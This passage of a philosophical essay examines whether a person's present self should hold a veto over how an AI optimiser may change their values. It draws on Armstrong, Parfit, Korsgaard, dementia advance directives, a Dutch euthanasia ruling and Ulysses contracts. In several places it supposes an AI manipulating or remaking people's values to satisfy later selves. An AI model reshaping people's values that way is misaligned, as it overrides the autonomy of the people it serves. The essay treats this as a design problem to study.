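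With the fence in place, Gandhi keeps $5 million and nearly all his pacifism, which is the best result available by his original values. But 95%-Gandhi would like to move the fence to 90%. The fence is useless if he can move it, and if he can't, it will hold him back however good his reasons are. Suppose that, at 95%, he had studied the history of genocide and come to believe that killing is sometimes necessary to prevent it. The fence would restrain him just as much as if he only wanted another million dollars.

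A standing veto for the first self is more flexible than a number chosen in advance, because he can judge each change when it comes up. One commenter on Armstrong's post would have the AI treat a change in someone's values like any other action. The AI would predict every later change that would follow, and decline to make the first one if the person as they are now would object to the result. This protects the original Gandhi and the first Armstrong. The commenter calls it safe but not ideal, because a deeply racist person would never accept a version of their own values without the racism.

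Another commenter asks us to imagine children who foresee that adults care more about work and less about play, and who want to prevent this change in themselves. A standing veto might let them succeed, but almost nobody would think that was good for them. Armstrong replied that his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute had considered whether it would be moral, or even required, to allow beings with an adult's intelligence and a child's preferences. Growing up is what made adults glad they grew up, so their verdict has the same weakness as converted Bob's.

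The commenter who described the racist's veto suggests a compromise: let the person's values move at most two or three steps from where they are now. The person could later raise or lower that limit if the future selves they could become within it would approve. Three steps are too few to get from ordinary altruism to destroying all life. But if a self at the third step can raise the limit, it is in the same position as 95%-Gandhi moving his fence.

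Passing the veto on at intervals gives something between the extremes. Suppose each holder of the veto tolerates a distance of ε from their own values, and the veto passes to the current self at fixed times. Then

greatest possible distance from the first self = ε × (1 + number of handovers so far)

For Gandhi, ε is five points. The table shows the most his pacifism could fall within 20 years, not counting a handover on the last day.

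| Time between handovers | Holders in 20 years | Greatest fall |
|---|---|---|
| No handovers | 1 | 5 points |
| 10 years | 2 | 10 points |
| 5 years | 4 | 20 points |
| 1 year | 20 | 100 points |

The limit applies equally to improvements. If the 18th-century man is 60 points away from accepting other people as his equals and also tolerates five points at a time, he needs twelve successive holders of the veto to get there. With annual handovers he could do it in the twelfth year, but with a handover every ten years he would not live long enough. Any interval that slows Gandhi down also slows this man down. The designers have to decide whether they worry more about allowing a decline or blocking an improvement before they know which kind of person they are dealing with.

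Designers could have a model of the first self check the current one from time to time, instead of handing the veto over. The right interval depends on how quickly the person is changing. If Gandhi takes a pill a day and loses one point each time, he will be down to about 70% by the first monthly check. Limiting the loss to five points between checks would require a check every five days. A powerful optimiser might change people much faster than one point a day. Designers would also need a way to reverse the changes, and 70%-Gandhi may not want to go back to 100%.

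Armstrong returned to his example in the Future of Life Institute interview. He thinks the chain fails because each new self has to satisfy only the one before, and that the only way to prevent this is to tie the later selves to the first. A person could look for what they, their idealised self and that self's idealised self would all think was good. In the altruist's case, the seventh self would then have to satisfy the first self's idea of compassion as well as the sixth's. This is at least as strict as a standing veto, since the first self still has to agree.

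He also allows a softer version, which averages a person's present preferences with those of their "reasonable" future selves. He expects this to be safe if using present preferences alone would be safe. But the person has to define "reasonable" now, partly by their present values, because some pressure could turn them into almost anyone, and his examples include a Nazi and saints. The first self no longer has a veto over each change but still decides which future selves to include, and the 18th-century man might exclude the ones who could have taught him something. Armstrong says he is fine with his values shifting as long as they don't shift arbitrarily, and he regards the difference between arbitrary and acceptable shifts as an unsolved part of the problem.

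Under a narrower veto, the first self could keep the right to refuse outcomes that they clearly understand and clearly reject, such as becoming a murderer or destroying all life, and leave everything they can't yet understand to later selves. That would stop Gandhi and the altruist from reaching those outcomes and still allow a good deal of growth. It would not help the 18th-century man, who thinks he understands equality and clearly rejects it.

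### Whether the last self has authority

Suppose the chain reaches its end and H_limit gives a verdict that horrifies the first self. On a popular view in the philosophy of value, what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value. If H_limit is that version, as it might seem to be, then the first self's horror would be a mistake.

The idealised self may be very hard to recognise, though, because anything like full information would require a mind far larger than a human one. Imagine that a version of Bob with a brain the size of a galaxy shows him its favourite world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something Bob has no concept for. It tells him that this is a little like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, and that the closest short answer to whether it is conscious is no. It also tells him that choosing a world of puppies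 playing in the grass instead would be a ridiculous mistake. This larger Bob might be right, or it might be an alien that happens to have grown out of Bob.

On this view, things are valuable for Bob because of his idealised self's attitudes. If values existed independently of anyone's opinion, we could in principle check those attitudes against them, but here there is nothing else to check against. What is valuable for Bob therefore depends on which way of idealising him is right. Reading the same books in a different order might give him different values, and more information wouldn't show which order was right.

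As with converted Bob, the final self's approval of the process that changed it is no evidence that the process was good. More checks wouldn't settle whether it was good either. Ten copies of Bob could think about each step for a thousand years before allowing it, but a hundred copies might find something the ten had missed, and someone would have to check the hundred copies' work too.

Agreement among the possible endpoints would be better evidence. If many ways of idealising Bob led to similar values, it would matter less which one we chose. Armstrong takes such convergence as a warning sign, but a commenter on his post objects that good procedures often lead from many starting points to a few good answers. Another jokes that it might mean objective morality exists. It seems convergence could be either a good sign or a bad one, and we couldn't tell which from the convergence alone.

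Even partial agreement among Bob's possible idealised selves could be useful. They might disagree about the patterns of light but all reject torturing cats. Bob could then be fairly confident that torturing cats would be a mistake for him, without deciding which self is the real authority.

The best defence of the chain against these doubts treats it as a useful rule of thumb, not a definition of what is good. Someone who is exhausted, cold or busy fending off a disaster is in a poor position to decide what matters. They can leave the question to a version of themselves who has slept and has time to think, and that version can arrange for a better one still. Each step is small, each self approves of the next, and the early steps fix such obvious problems that hardly anyone would dispute them. The chain helps most in these first few steps. Once the obvious problems are gone, deciding how to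 improve oneself is as difficult as the questions about value that the chain was supposed to answer.

Even the first steps can involve a choice of values. A person has many conflicting desires, and resting, calming down or getting away from other people may strengthen some and weaken others. Original Gandhi might find after a month's retreat that he cared more about inner peace and less about politics. He could see this as progress or as a loss, and he will be more inclined to see it as progress after the retreat than before it.

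It seems most reasonable to treat later selves as advisers. Someone can give great weight to a future self who is recognisably continuous with them and has only learned more, and less weight to selves whose reasons they can no longer follow. If Bob's idealised self turned out to be a monster, Bob could refuse to become him, even if every step on the way had looked like an improvement. But Bob would have to refuse early, because after a few steps the decision would be made by a later self who found the monster a little less objectionable.

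## Whether the future self is the same person

Bob's right to refuse a change seems to be a right over his own life, because the mind is his and he will have to live with whatever happens to it. This defence of the veto is harder to make if the man who exists after the change might not be Bob.

If converted Bob is the same person as original Bob, the life is his too and he is the one still living it, so his view of it seems to count for at least as much as the view he held before. Original Bob got to decide only because he came first. If converted Bob is a different person, original Bob is deciding whether someone else may exist, and a right to run one's own life doesn't include that decision.

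Philosophers understand "the same person" in several quite different ways, and the present self's authority may depend on which of them is right.

### One man with different opinions

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, distinguishes qualitative identity, which is exact likeness, from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. In his example, two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, but if somebody paints one of them red, it is still the same ball. People who say that a man is "no longer the same person" after an accident normally mean that his character has changed, and they assume that he still exists.

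Original Bob and converted Bob are numerically the same person. On a physical account of identity that Parfit sets out, people continue to exist as long as enough of their brain survives to be the brain of a living person, and watching conspiracy videos doesn't prevent that. Bob's authority over his life would therefore never fade, however much he changed. But this doesn't favour the present self. Numerical identity has no degrees, so it gives converted Bob the same claim over the whole of his life as it gives original Bob.

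Psychological accounts can set stricter conditions for survival. On one version that Parfit describes, a person's character can change radically and still be continuous if the change has a normal cause, such as deliberate effort, growing older or a natural response to experience. A radical and unwanted change caused by tampering with the brain would break the continuity. This version could support a veto over some of the changes that an optimiser might force on people, but not over Bob's conversion, since watching videos is an experience and believing them is a natural enough response. Parfit also describes wider versions that accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all, and he argues that we need not choose between them. He suggests that someone with an artificial eye may not strictly be seeing, but that what they have is just as good.

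### Survival by degrees

Parfit argues that identity is not what matters, and he puts more weight on psychological connectedness, which is the holding of direct links between a person at two times. These links include remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, and keeping a belief, desire or character trait. A person may have thousands of them with himself yesterday and far fewer with himself twenty years ago. Parfit calls connectedness strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly everyone's life. Psychological continuity is a chain of strongly connected days, so an old man can be continuous with a boy he barely remembers being.

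Strong connectedness can't be identity. If Bob is the same person each day as he was the day before, then Bob as an old man must be the same person as Bob as a boy. But Bob can be strongly connected each day to himself the day before without the old man being strongly connected to the boy.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) compares people with nations. The Norman Conquest weakened some of the continuities that made up England, and we may not know whether to say that the nation survived. But once we know what happened to its people and political system, there is nothing further to find out. Parfit thinks the same is true of people. Where the connections within a life are weak, he thinks we can naturally speak of someone's earlier and later selves.

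He then assumes that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it matters less, and in extreme cases not at all. A convict who has changed greatly since the crime may therefore deserve less punishment, and a promise may bind a distant later self only weakly. A veto, like a promise, is an earlier self's attempt to settle something for a later one, so its authority would presumably weaken in the same way.

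If Bob's authority over a later self depends only on his connectedness with that self, his veto has no weight against complete replacement, the change most people would be keenest to refuse. Suppose, for illustration, that connectedness runs from 0 to 1, that Bob's authority equals his connectedness with the later self, and that the seriousness of his complaint equals the connectedness he would lose. Multiplying the two gives his veto a weight of 0.09 against a self connected to him at 0.9, 0.25 at 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1, and 0 at 0. The veto is therefore strongest against being half changed. Other formulas would put the peak elsewhere, but Bob would still have no authority over a self with which he had no connectedness.

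Parfit claims that his view makes such conclusions more plausible, not that it entails them. If people can inherit their parents' commitments, for example, later selves could inherit the commitments of earlier ones.

### The Russian and his wife

Parfit illustrates the point about promises with a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. The young man means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, so if he loses them, she should regard the man who is asking as a later self and not as him.

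His ideals do fade, and in middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might well feel obligated to two people, and feel that revoking it would betray the young man she married.

He contrasts this with a smoker who makes a friend promise never to hand over a cigarette. The friend can ignore later begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. Most people think that the recipient of a promise can always release the person who made it, as long as nothing clouds the recipient's judgement. The middle-aged Russian is neither ill nor confused, so his wife can believe that he cannot release her only if she thinks that, in some sense, she made her promise to somebody else.

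The example makes it understandable that someone could stay loyal to a person's earlier self, even against that person's considered wishes now. It doesn't show that the young man was entitled to such loyalty. Parfit relies on the principle that only the self who received a promise can release the person who made it, but he also finds it plausible that a self can bind only itself. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the young man breaks the second principle. If the older man is a different self, the estates that the young man signed away are the older man's inheritance.

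The wife is also twenty years older. Beck argues that if she too has become a new self, she never made the promise. Her husband's change of self may also have made her a widow, in which case she can't give consent as his wife. If they have both changed only in part, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his right to release her. Beck says no one knows whether these cancel each other out. An AI system that held such a promise might change less than a wife would, but only until its developers updated it.

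Beck adds in a later paper, *Going Narrative*, that Parfit says only that the wife "might plausibly" see things this way. That leaves room for her to think, just as plausibly, that her husband has survived and released her.

Much of the example's appeal may come from the young man's ideals. In a reversed version, a young landowner intends to keep his peasants in misery and fears that age will soften him. He puts the estate under a brutal steward, signs a document to keep it that way, and has his wife promise never to let him undo it. Twenty years later he is ashamed and begs her to relent. He has changed as much as the socialist did, and the promise has the same form, but hardly anyone would want her to keep it.

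The socialist also asks for less than a self-veto, which would let him refuse any future in which he became the older man. He wants only to limit what the older man can do with the land.

### A threshold of connectedness

Designers might try to use connectedness without asking whose ideals are better. They could let the present self veto only futures in which connectedness falls below a fixed level, since in those futures the present self would, in effect, be replaced.

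Suppose, for illustration, that 97% of a person's connections with their starting self survive each year of ordinary life, and that converting Bob takes a month and breaks 5% of his. A threshold of 50% would have these results:

| | Connections remaining | Veto applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob after his conversion | 95% | No |
| Anyone after 10 ordinary years | 74% | No |
| Anyone after 20 ordinary years | 54% | No |
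| Anyone after 30 ordinary years | 40% | Yes |

The rule would let the AI convert Bob and would let a twenty-year-old veto the person they would become in middle age. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because it would have to be above 95% to prevent Bob's conversion, and an ordinary person would then fail to meet it within two years.

No level of connectedness is a natural cut-off. Parfit imagines surgeons who replace more and more of his cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. If they replace only a few, he wakes up much as he was, but if they replace them all, Garbo wakes up, with no connection to him. In between, each case differs only trivially from the next. Parfit argues that any point past which we call the result someone else would be arbitrary, and so could not justify treating one case as survival and the next as something like death. An arbitrary point could hardly justify giving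 someone a veto in one case and denying it in the next.

Laws often draw arbitrary lines, but these are defensible when they roughly fit what people care about. A voting age of eighteen has this fit because most people are more mature at eighteen than at ten, even if nothing happens on the birthday itself. A threshold of connectedness lacks even this rough fit, as the table shows.

One repair is to count only the connections that would have survived under the inaction baseline. Ordinary ageing would then not count as a loss, because it would happen anyway. But the repair does not help Bob, whose conversion still breaks only 5% of his connections. It might well also block the medication for Sharon, the depressed painter, because the medication changes her personality and ends her career.

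Counting connections also leaves out why they broke. Parfit (1971) proposes dividing a life into successive selves where character changes markedly, and remarks that the nature and cause of the change would matter too. People also mind some losses much less than others. Someone who has always wanted to be less timid would hardly regret losing the connections that came from timidity, and might feel closer to a bolder future self than to their present one. Designers could give more weight to the connections that each person values. But then the changes covered by the veto would again depend on the present self's values, and the threshold would only be a complicated way of consulting them.

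### One life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard replies to Parfit that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one person over time, whatever the metaphysical facts. She first asks why people regard themselves as one person at a single moment. Surgeons have sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, and in experiments the halves can then act as though unaware of each other. If the halves tried to move the body in conflicting ways, neither would get anything done. Everybody has conflicting desires and only one body, so they need a way to decide what to do. They also have to think of themselves as choosing among those desires, rather than just waiting to see which is strongest.

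The same reasoning applies over time, because careers, friendships and families take years. Korsgaard writes that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual order of explanation. She doubts that the idea of a "merely present self" makes sense, since someone carrying out a plan must already identify with the person who will finish it.

On this account, Bob refuses as someone partway through a life, whose projects the conversion might wreck, rather than as a single moment trying to control later ones. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which is a single agent because its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together. If we extend her comparison, today's government acts for a state that will outlast it. It can make long-term plans and refuse to let a foreign power replace it, but its successors can change those plans by the proper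 procedure. Bob could likewise refuse to let an optimiser remake him, but he would have no right to stop himself from changing his own mind later.

How far Korsgaard's argument protects Bob as he changes depends on what he goes on to do. If he keeps his job, his marriage and most of his plans, he remains one agent, and the converted Bob has as much authority to act for that agent as the original Bob had. If he drops everything, the original and converted Bob share few projects, and Korsgaard concedes that sharing a body is not enough to unify someone over time. Her argument is therefore most useful against changes that would destroy the projects people already have, and it protects foolish projects as well as it protects worthwhile ones.

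She also challenges the original dilemma's assumption that if converted Bob is Bob, original Bob must treat converted Bob's desires as reasons. Even if metaphysics could show that they are the same person, the obligation would still need a further argument about what people ought to do.

### Sympathy for an earlier self

The philosopher Marya Schechtman uses the Russian to argue for a narrative view, on which people survive to the extent that they go on living their lives. According to Beck, she argues that the older man fully continues the younger one only if he has "empathic access" to his earlier values as well as memories, meaning that he still has some sympathy for those values and feels their force, even if other considerations now outweigh them.

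Schechtman varies Parfit's story of the Russian socialist who stops wanting to give his land away. In her versions, he might learn that his comrades are corrupt, or that the peasants would use the wealth in ways that prolong their own subjugation. Or he might come to see his socialism as a decent but naive response to real injustice. He still changes his mind about the land, but he understands from the inside why he once wanted to give it away. Schechtman therefore sees development in these cases, whereas she sees a loss of self in Parfit's version.

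The present self's claim against a change would then be strong if the change would make its values alien to the later self, and weak if the later self could recognise the change as growth. Designers could ask whether Bob, after his conversion, still feels some pull towards the sources he used to trust or is merely baffled that he ever trusted them. This is a better question than how many connections to his earlier self remain, since a person could lose many of them and still feel that pull.

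Beck thinks Schechtman has stated her theory of survival without arguing for it, and he doubts that closeness to an earlier self requires sympathy. He cringes at what he did at sixteen, and he says he would not cringe without a rich connection to that boy. An optimiser might also pass the test easily, by leaving converted Bob fond of the trusting man he used to be. Many converts to a cause do talk about their past selves in roughly that way.

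### Later selves as other people

Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* defends the view on which identity matters least. A time-slice is a person at one moment. Hedden argues that, when judging rationality, two time-slices of one person are related in much the same way as time-slices of two different people. On this view, what someone ought to believe depends on their present state of mind, and their past opinions matter only through the traces they have left there.

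Hedden thinks that what a person ought to believe doesn't depend on whether she is the same person as someone who existed earlier. To support this, he imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body, and builds exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman, but Hedden thinks we can say what each duplicate ought to believe once we know what evidence she has.

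Hedden's paper covers only beliefs and leaves preferences to later work. If we extended the idea to values, neither the present self nor later selves would have special authority over the other, however much the person changed. Hedden rejects the principle that people should defer to the beliefs they expect to have, and thinks they should defer only to those they regard as experts. Original Bob therefore has no reason to start believing in conspiracies just because he foresees that he will. But his opinion of what converted Bob should believe would have no more standing than that of anyone else with the same evidence.

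If later selves are like other people, the present self may owe them something. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) treats a person's selves as if they were distinct, much as Pettigrew does when he weights their values, and holds that they really are distinct when the person's core principles change. She holds that present and future selves are equally entitled to live by their own principles, and that the present self has more power only because it comes first. She concludes that the present self must protect the conditions any later self would need, such as health, education and basic freedoms. A young athlete may train for a professional career but should also get an education, in case her later self wants a different life.

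Viganò gives the later self a veto over plans that the earlier self made. This veto applies to selves who already exist, so it doesn't directly settle whether original Bob may prevent converted Bob from appearing. Viganò holds that suicide violates the future self's right because it leaves no later self able to pursue anything. She allows that weightier reasons, such as ending the pain of a terminal illness, may override that right. A self-veto would still leave a later Bob, though not the one who believes in conspiracies. Her theory therefore seems to limit how Bob may treat his later self more than it limits his choice of who that self will be.

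### What people say about changed people

Psychologists have studied which changes lead people to think someone has become a different person. In *The Essential Moral Self*, Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) found that moral traits mattered most. For example, people thought that losing one's conscience threatened identity more than losing the memories of one's life. The same researchers later found a similar emphasis on moral change among relatives of people with dementia and other neurodegenerative diseases.

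The direction of the change matters too. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia told participants about a man whose character changed after a brain injury. Participants were more inclined to say he was not the same person if he had gone from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind.

These answers may not be about numerical identity, because people often use "a different person" to mean a changed one. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues (2022), in *One: But Not the Same*, revisited both findings in two preregistered studies. Instead of relying on the phrase "same person", they looked at how people used names and pronouns for the man before and after. They found no evidence that either difference affected judgements of numerical identity when measured this way.

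Even if the original findings were about numerical identity, they would not show who should have authority over a change. A man who turns cruel still owns his house and can still refuse an operation, whatever his neighbours think he has become. Tobia's result also suggests that people's judgments about whether someone survived a change depend partly on whether they think the change was good. A veto limited to changes that seem to produce a different person would therefore tend to cover the changes that the people asked regard as decline. The verdict could also depend on which Bob is asked, since original Bob would probably say that conversion had destroyed him, while converted Bob might say that he had finally become himself.

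### Consent to what happens now

Defenders of the veto can answer the dilemma without settling whether converted Bob is the same person as original Bob. A surgeon needs consent from the patient before the operation, and can't override a refusal because the patient will be grateful afterward. Similarly, an AI that sets out to change Bob acts on original Bob, since he is the one present at the time. If he will survive the change, he is refusing something that would be done to him, and if he won't, he is refusing to be replaced. Few people think a man must give up his life because a more contented one could take his place.

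This seems to be the best reply to the charge that the veto lets one person decide whether another exists. Converted Bob's absence is a side effect of leaving original Bob alone. The reply also makes sense of a fear that Parfit illustrates with a passage from Proust. The narrator dreads losing his friends, and dreads even more that he will one day feel no grief for them, because by then his self will have changed. The later man's contentment is part of what he fears, so pointing to it would hardly reassure him.

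The reply covers less than a full self-veto because it protects Bob only from what the AI does to him, not from changes that come with age or that he makes himself. It also supports a veto on methods better than a veto on end states. If Bob's own reading and friendships were going to produce a self he would hate, he could not complain that anyone was operating on him.

Another reply accepts that survival comes in degrees and uses this to limit what manipulation can achieve. The more someone manipulates Bob's values, the less of him remains to enjoy the result. A change therefore benefits him only if the gain in welfare outweighs the loss of identity. A simple version, with invented numbers, would multiply the welfare of a future life by its connectedness with the present self:

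| | Welfare per year | Connectedness | Value to the present self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharon without medication | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Sharon with medication | 7 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Chloe unaltered | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Chloe after the magnificent alteration | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

On these figures, Sharon should take the medication and Chloe should refuse the scientist's offer to rebuild her as a happier person, which matches most people's intuitions. Hawkins, who doubted that identity could distinguish the two cases, could fairly object that these conclusions depend entirely on the connectedness figures. Someone could easily argue that Sharon's figure should be lower.

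This discount is also much weaker than a veto. An optimiser that could give the altered Chloe a welfare of more than 54 a year would be entitled to go ahead, however strongly the present Chloe objected. It could also keep the discount small by changing very little. If a man kept his memories, temperament and intelligence but stopped loving his wife, few people would call him someone else, and his connectedness might still be 0.95, but he may have lost what he cared about most. Deliberate manipulation probably does usually disrupt people more than ordinary development, but a careful optimiser could be an exception.

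### Future selves as new minds

A more radical proposal gives up the idea of a continuing person. Each mind exists for a moment and has wishes about which minds should exist next. It usually wants one very much like itself, and may want others too. A powerful AI would take into account all these wishes, the conflicts between them, and limits such as computing power, then create the next set of minds. What we call a person would be a series of minds that mostly want the series to continue.

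Someone who holds this view can accept that original Bob is expressing an opinion about whether another mind should exist. People have such opinions all the time, as prospective parents do. Original Bob can have a legitimate wish about converted Bob even if they are not the same person.

But original Bob's wish about which Bob exists tomorrow doesn't by itself give him a veto, since his sister has such wishes too, and so might the people who sell conspiracy theories. If his wish is to count for more than theirs, the proposal needs a reason that doesn't depend on identity. The most likely reason is that converted Bob would take over original Bob's body, home and marriage, so original Bob has far more to lose than anyone else. This would give his wish great weight, though perhaps not enough to override every other consideration.

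Under the proposal, the AI should also probably create only minds that would consent, looking back, to having existed. Converted Bob would gladly consent, so this safeguard for new minds would do nothing for original Bob, who would have to rely on how heavily the AI weighed his wish. The proposal still needs a way for the AI to work out what a mind wishes about its successors, which is much the same problem as building an accurate model of the present self.

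## Earlier selves binding later ones in medicine and law

Doctors and judges already deal with people who asked for one thing while they were well and resist it later. Their rules show when societies have let an earlier self's wishes override what the person wants now, but they can't settle who is right about Bob.

Only some self-vetoes raise the question of whether an earlier self may bind a later one. If original Bob refuses the conspiracy theories and the AI leaves him alone, no later self is overridden. Under a standing veto, the first self's refusal still applies after a later self has come to disagree, much as when a patient with dementia has left written instructions.

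### Margo's directive

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for following such instructions. He separates two kinds of interest (Franklin-Hall, 2024, *Remaining True to Ourselves*). Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in what makes a life go better, such as achievements, close relationships and living up to one's ideals. People can be mistaken about their critical interests, but Dworkin thinks their own convictions partly determine what those interests are. If someone with advanced dementia no longer has any view of their life as a whole, Dworkin says we should go by the view they used to have.

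Dworkin's example is Margo, a woman with dementia. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* quotes a description of her as "carefree, always cheerful". Suppose she signed a directive before her illness that refused life-prolonging treatment, and she now has pneumonia that antibiotics might cure. Although treating her seems kind, since she enjoys her life, Dworkin argues that ignoring the directive would be the greater cruelty because it would compromise her autonomy and dignity.

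Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, sides with the present patient. In a passage that Franklin-Hall quotes, she holds that the interests of patients like Margo depend on their present physical and mental capacities. She calls it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy, which may matter to most competent people, affect the wellbeing of many severely impaired patients. She also points out that people can be wrong about what life with dementia will be like, a worry that the survey of people with locked-in syndrome gives some support.

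The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska accepts much of Dworkin's framework, but in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* she disputes his claims that patients with dementia lose the capacity to form critical interests and the capacity for autonomy. As Franklin-Hall reports her view, valuing something requires only that a person can say roughly why it is good and accept that they might be wrong. It doesn't require a theory of their whole life, and many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things in this way.

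One of Jaworska's cases is Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who once thought it completely unacceptable to withhold lifesaving treatment. His faith faded as Alzheimer's disease weakened his capacity for complex reasoning. Now he is grieving for his wife and says he is ready to die. If he can still value things in Jaworska's sense, his present view is the one to follow, as it would be for anyone else whose values had changed. In later work she relaxed this requirement further, so that a sustained capacity to care about something is enough.

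Dworkin and Jaworska disagree about Margo and Mr O'Connor, but neither would give original Bob authority over converted Bob. Although Dworkin defends the earlier self, both philosophers consult it only after the later self has lost some capacity. Converted Bob has lost none. He has opinions about his life as a whole, can explain them, and cares a good deal about them.

### Whether the person changed their mind

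Franklin-Hall thinks it is a mistake to ask which self has authority over everything at once. He imagines Ms Bell, who always wanted her heirlooms to stay in the family. At eighty-five she has dementia and happily gives them away to neighbours, but she still cares about making other people happy. On Jaworska's later view, her old wish about the heirlooms no longer counts, because she can still care about something. If by eighty-eight she can't care about anything, her old wish would count again. Franklin-Hall finds this very strange, and it does seem odd that a wish about heirlooms should depend on whether she still cares about something unrelated.

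Franklin-Hall proposes asking, for each value a person has dropped, whether they can still understand and appreciate why they held it. If they can, they are answerable for dropping it, meaning it makes sense to ask them why they changed their mind. Their present view then replaces the old one. If they can't, they never revised the old value, and it still counts towards what is good for them. He quotes the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, who says of a patient like this that she "did not change her mind, the disease changed her mind".

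The test explains why present values normally win. People make up their minds over time, so an outsider who weighs someone's values at thirty and at fifty equally, seeing no obvious reason to prefer the later ones, ignores the fact that the person reconsidered. Franklin-Hall's example is Don, who meant to stay a bachelor and is now delighted to have a wife and child. He finds his old outlook alien but can still see what was attractive about a life without family responsibilities, so his old preference has no further claim on him. Mr O'Connor may no longer be able to grasp his religious convictions at all. If so, Franklin-Hall would give them some weight, but would not necessarily let them decide the matter.

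Sometimes an old value that still counts conflicts with what the person cares about now. In such cases, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person just before the illness, watching their present life with sympathy, and asking what they would want if they were about to take their impaired self's place. He admits that this gives the earlier self some priority, since the earlier self is the one whose mind we imagine changing, but argues that only the unimpaired person can consider both points of view.

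This test is more discriminating than Dworkin's, but it still favours converted Bob. He can remember why he trusted ordinary news and could probably explain it well, so he is answerable for having stopped. The test would protect original Bob's values only if the AI had damaged his ability to understand them, so an AI that persuades people without making them less intelligent would always pass.

The test also gives a surprising result for Chloe, whom the scientist offers to rebuild. Franklin-Hall considers someone who loses all memory of her past but is otherwise unimpaired, and concludes that her former values stop counting as long as she can re-examine the reasons for them. The altered Chloe could do that if anyone told her what she used to care about. Her old values would then no longer count, even though she never decided to give them up.

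Franklin-Hall designed the test for dementia. He mentions in a footnote that a person's values might also need to be free from manipulation to carry authority, but he leaves that question aside, and it is most of the problem in Bob's case. Franklin-Hall also limits his argument to what is good for a person, and says it does not follow that others should always act on it.

### A written request for euthanasia

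Dutch courts have had to decide a conflict of this kind, in a case that Pans (2022) summarises. A woman of 74 with advanced dementia had made written requests for euthanasia in 2012 and 2015. She had recently moved to a nursing home, where she was confused, angry and frightened, cried a great deal and wandered at night. She could no longer properly express a wish for euthanasia, and her wish to die came and went.

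The woman's doctor secretly put a sedative in her coffee and then ended her life, without discussing her wish for euthanasia with her. The woman rose up during the injection, and observers could not tell whether she was resisting or merely startled. Her written requests were also unclear. The one from 2012 asked for euthanasia to be performed while she was still somewhat competent, but she no longer was when the doctor acted.

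Prosecutors brought the doctor to trial, and the district court ruled that she had acted with due care. In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld that ruling and set out when a doctor may follow such a request:

- The patient must have specifically asked for euthanasia in the situation where advanced dementia leaves them unable to express their will. Doctors may look beyond the wording to other evidence of what the patient intended.
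- The patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. This will mainly be physical suffering from another condition, but the dementia itself can cause it.
- The doctor should normally consult two independent doctors beforehand instead of one.
- The doctor may not go ahead if the patient's behaviour or words show that their actual condition is not the one the request describes.

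The court also accepted that a doctor can have reason to give medication in advance because the patient might behave unpredictably during the procedure. The review committees, which assess each case afterwards, changed their code after the ruling. The Euthanasiecommissie's *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018* confirms that a doctor may treat the written statement as the request the law requires.

The earlier self won this case, but the ruling gives her much less authority than Dworkin would. A cheerful patient like Margo could not receive euthanasia under these conditions, whatever she had written, because she is not suffering unbearably. The earlier request prevails only when the later self is in a very bad state, so the two selves' interests conflict less than their words or behaviour might suggest. The ruling also permits doctors to follow a request but does not oblige them to.

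What the later self says and does still counts as evidence about whether the request applies, but no longer as a decision to withdraw it. This gives whoever interprets the request a lot of power, since the woman who wrote it can't explain what she meant. A model of original Bob that applied his veto years later would have the same power, and it would be interpreting his wishes about futures much stranger than life in a nursing home.

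Wijsbek (2022) writes in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that the verdict put a "(provisional)" end to the legal debate. The Supreme Court remarked that these cases will always involve very difficult considerations and that their outcome will never be self-evident.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

People with bipolar disorder usually recover between episodes of mania or severe depression, so they can later say what they think of how they were treated. People with dementia rarely can. During an episode, someone may refuse treatment that they would want when well, and the delay can do lasting harm.

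Some people therefore sign a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, which tells clinicians in advance to overrule that refusal. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without sailing to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas to be released.

Few countries give these directives legal force. Research in Germany, the Netherlands and England found them in use only in the Netherlands, where the law has provided for them since 2008 (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). When the bill was before the Dutch senate, the government said the bill would let patients keep control of their treatment, because doctors could step in before a patient became dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory treatment (Eerste Kamer, 2006).

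The current Dutch law, whose text Officiële Bekendmakingen publishes, works as follows:

1. The patient and the clinician responsible for their care write down the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin, what it may consist of, how long it may last and when it must end. They also set an expiry date for the directive and list the relatives to contact.
2. An independent doctor or other approved expert states whether the patient is able to judge their own interests in the matter.
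3. The patient, the clinician and the institution's medical director sign the directive.
4. If the circumstances arise, a judge must authorise the care. A leaflet from the care provider GGZ WNB tells patients that treatment will then go ahead even if they resist.

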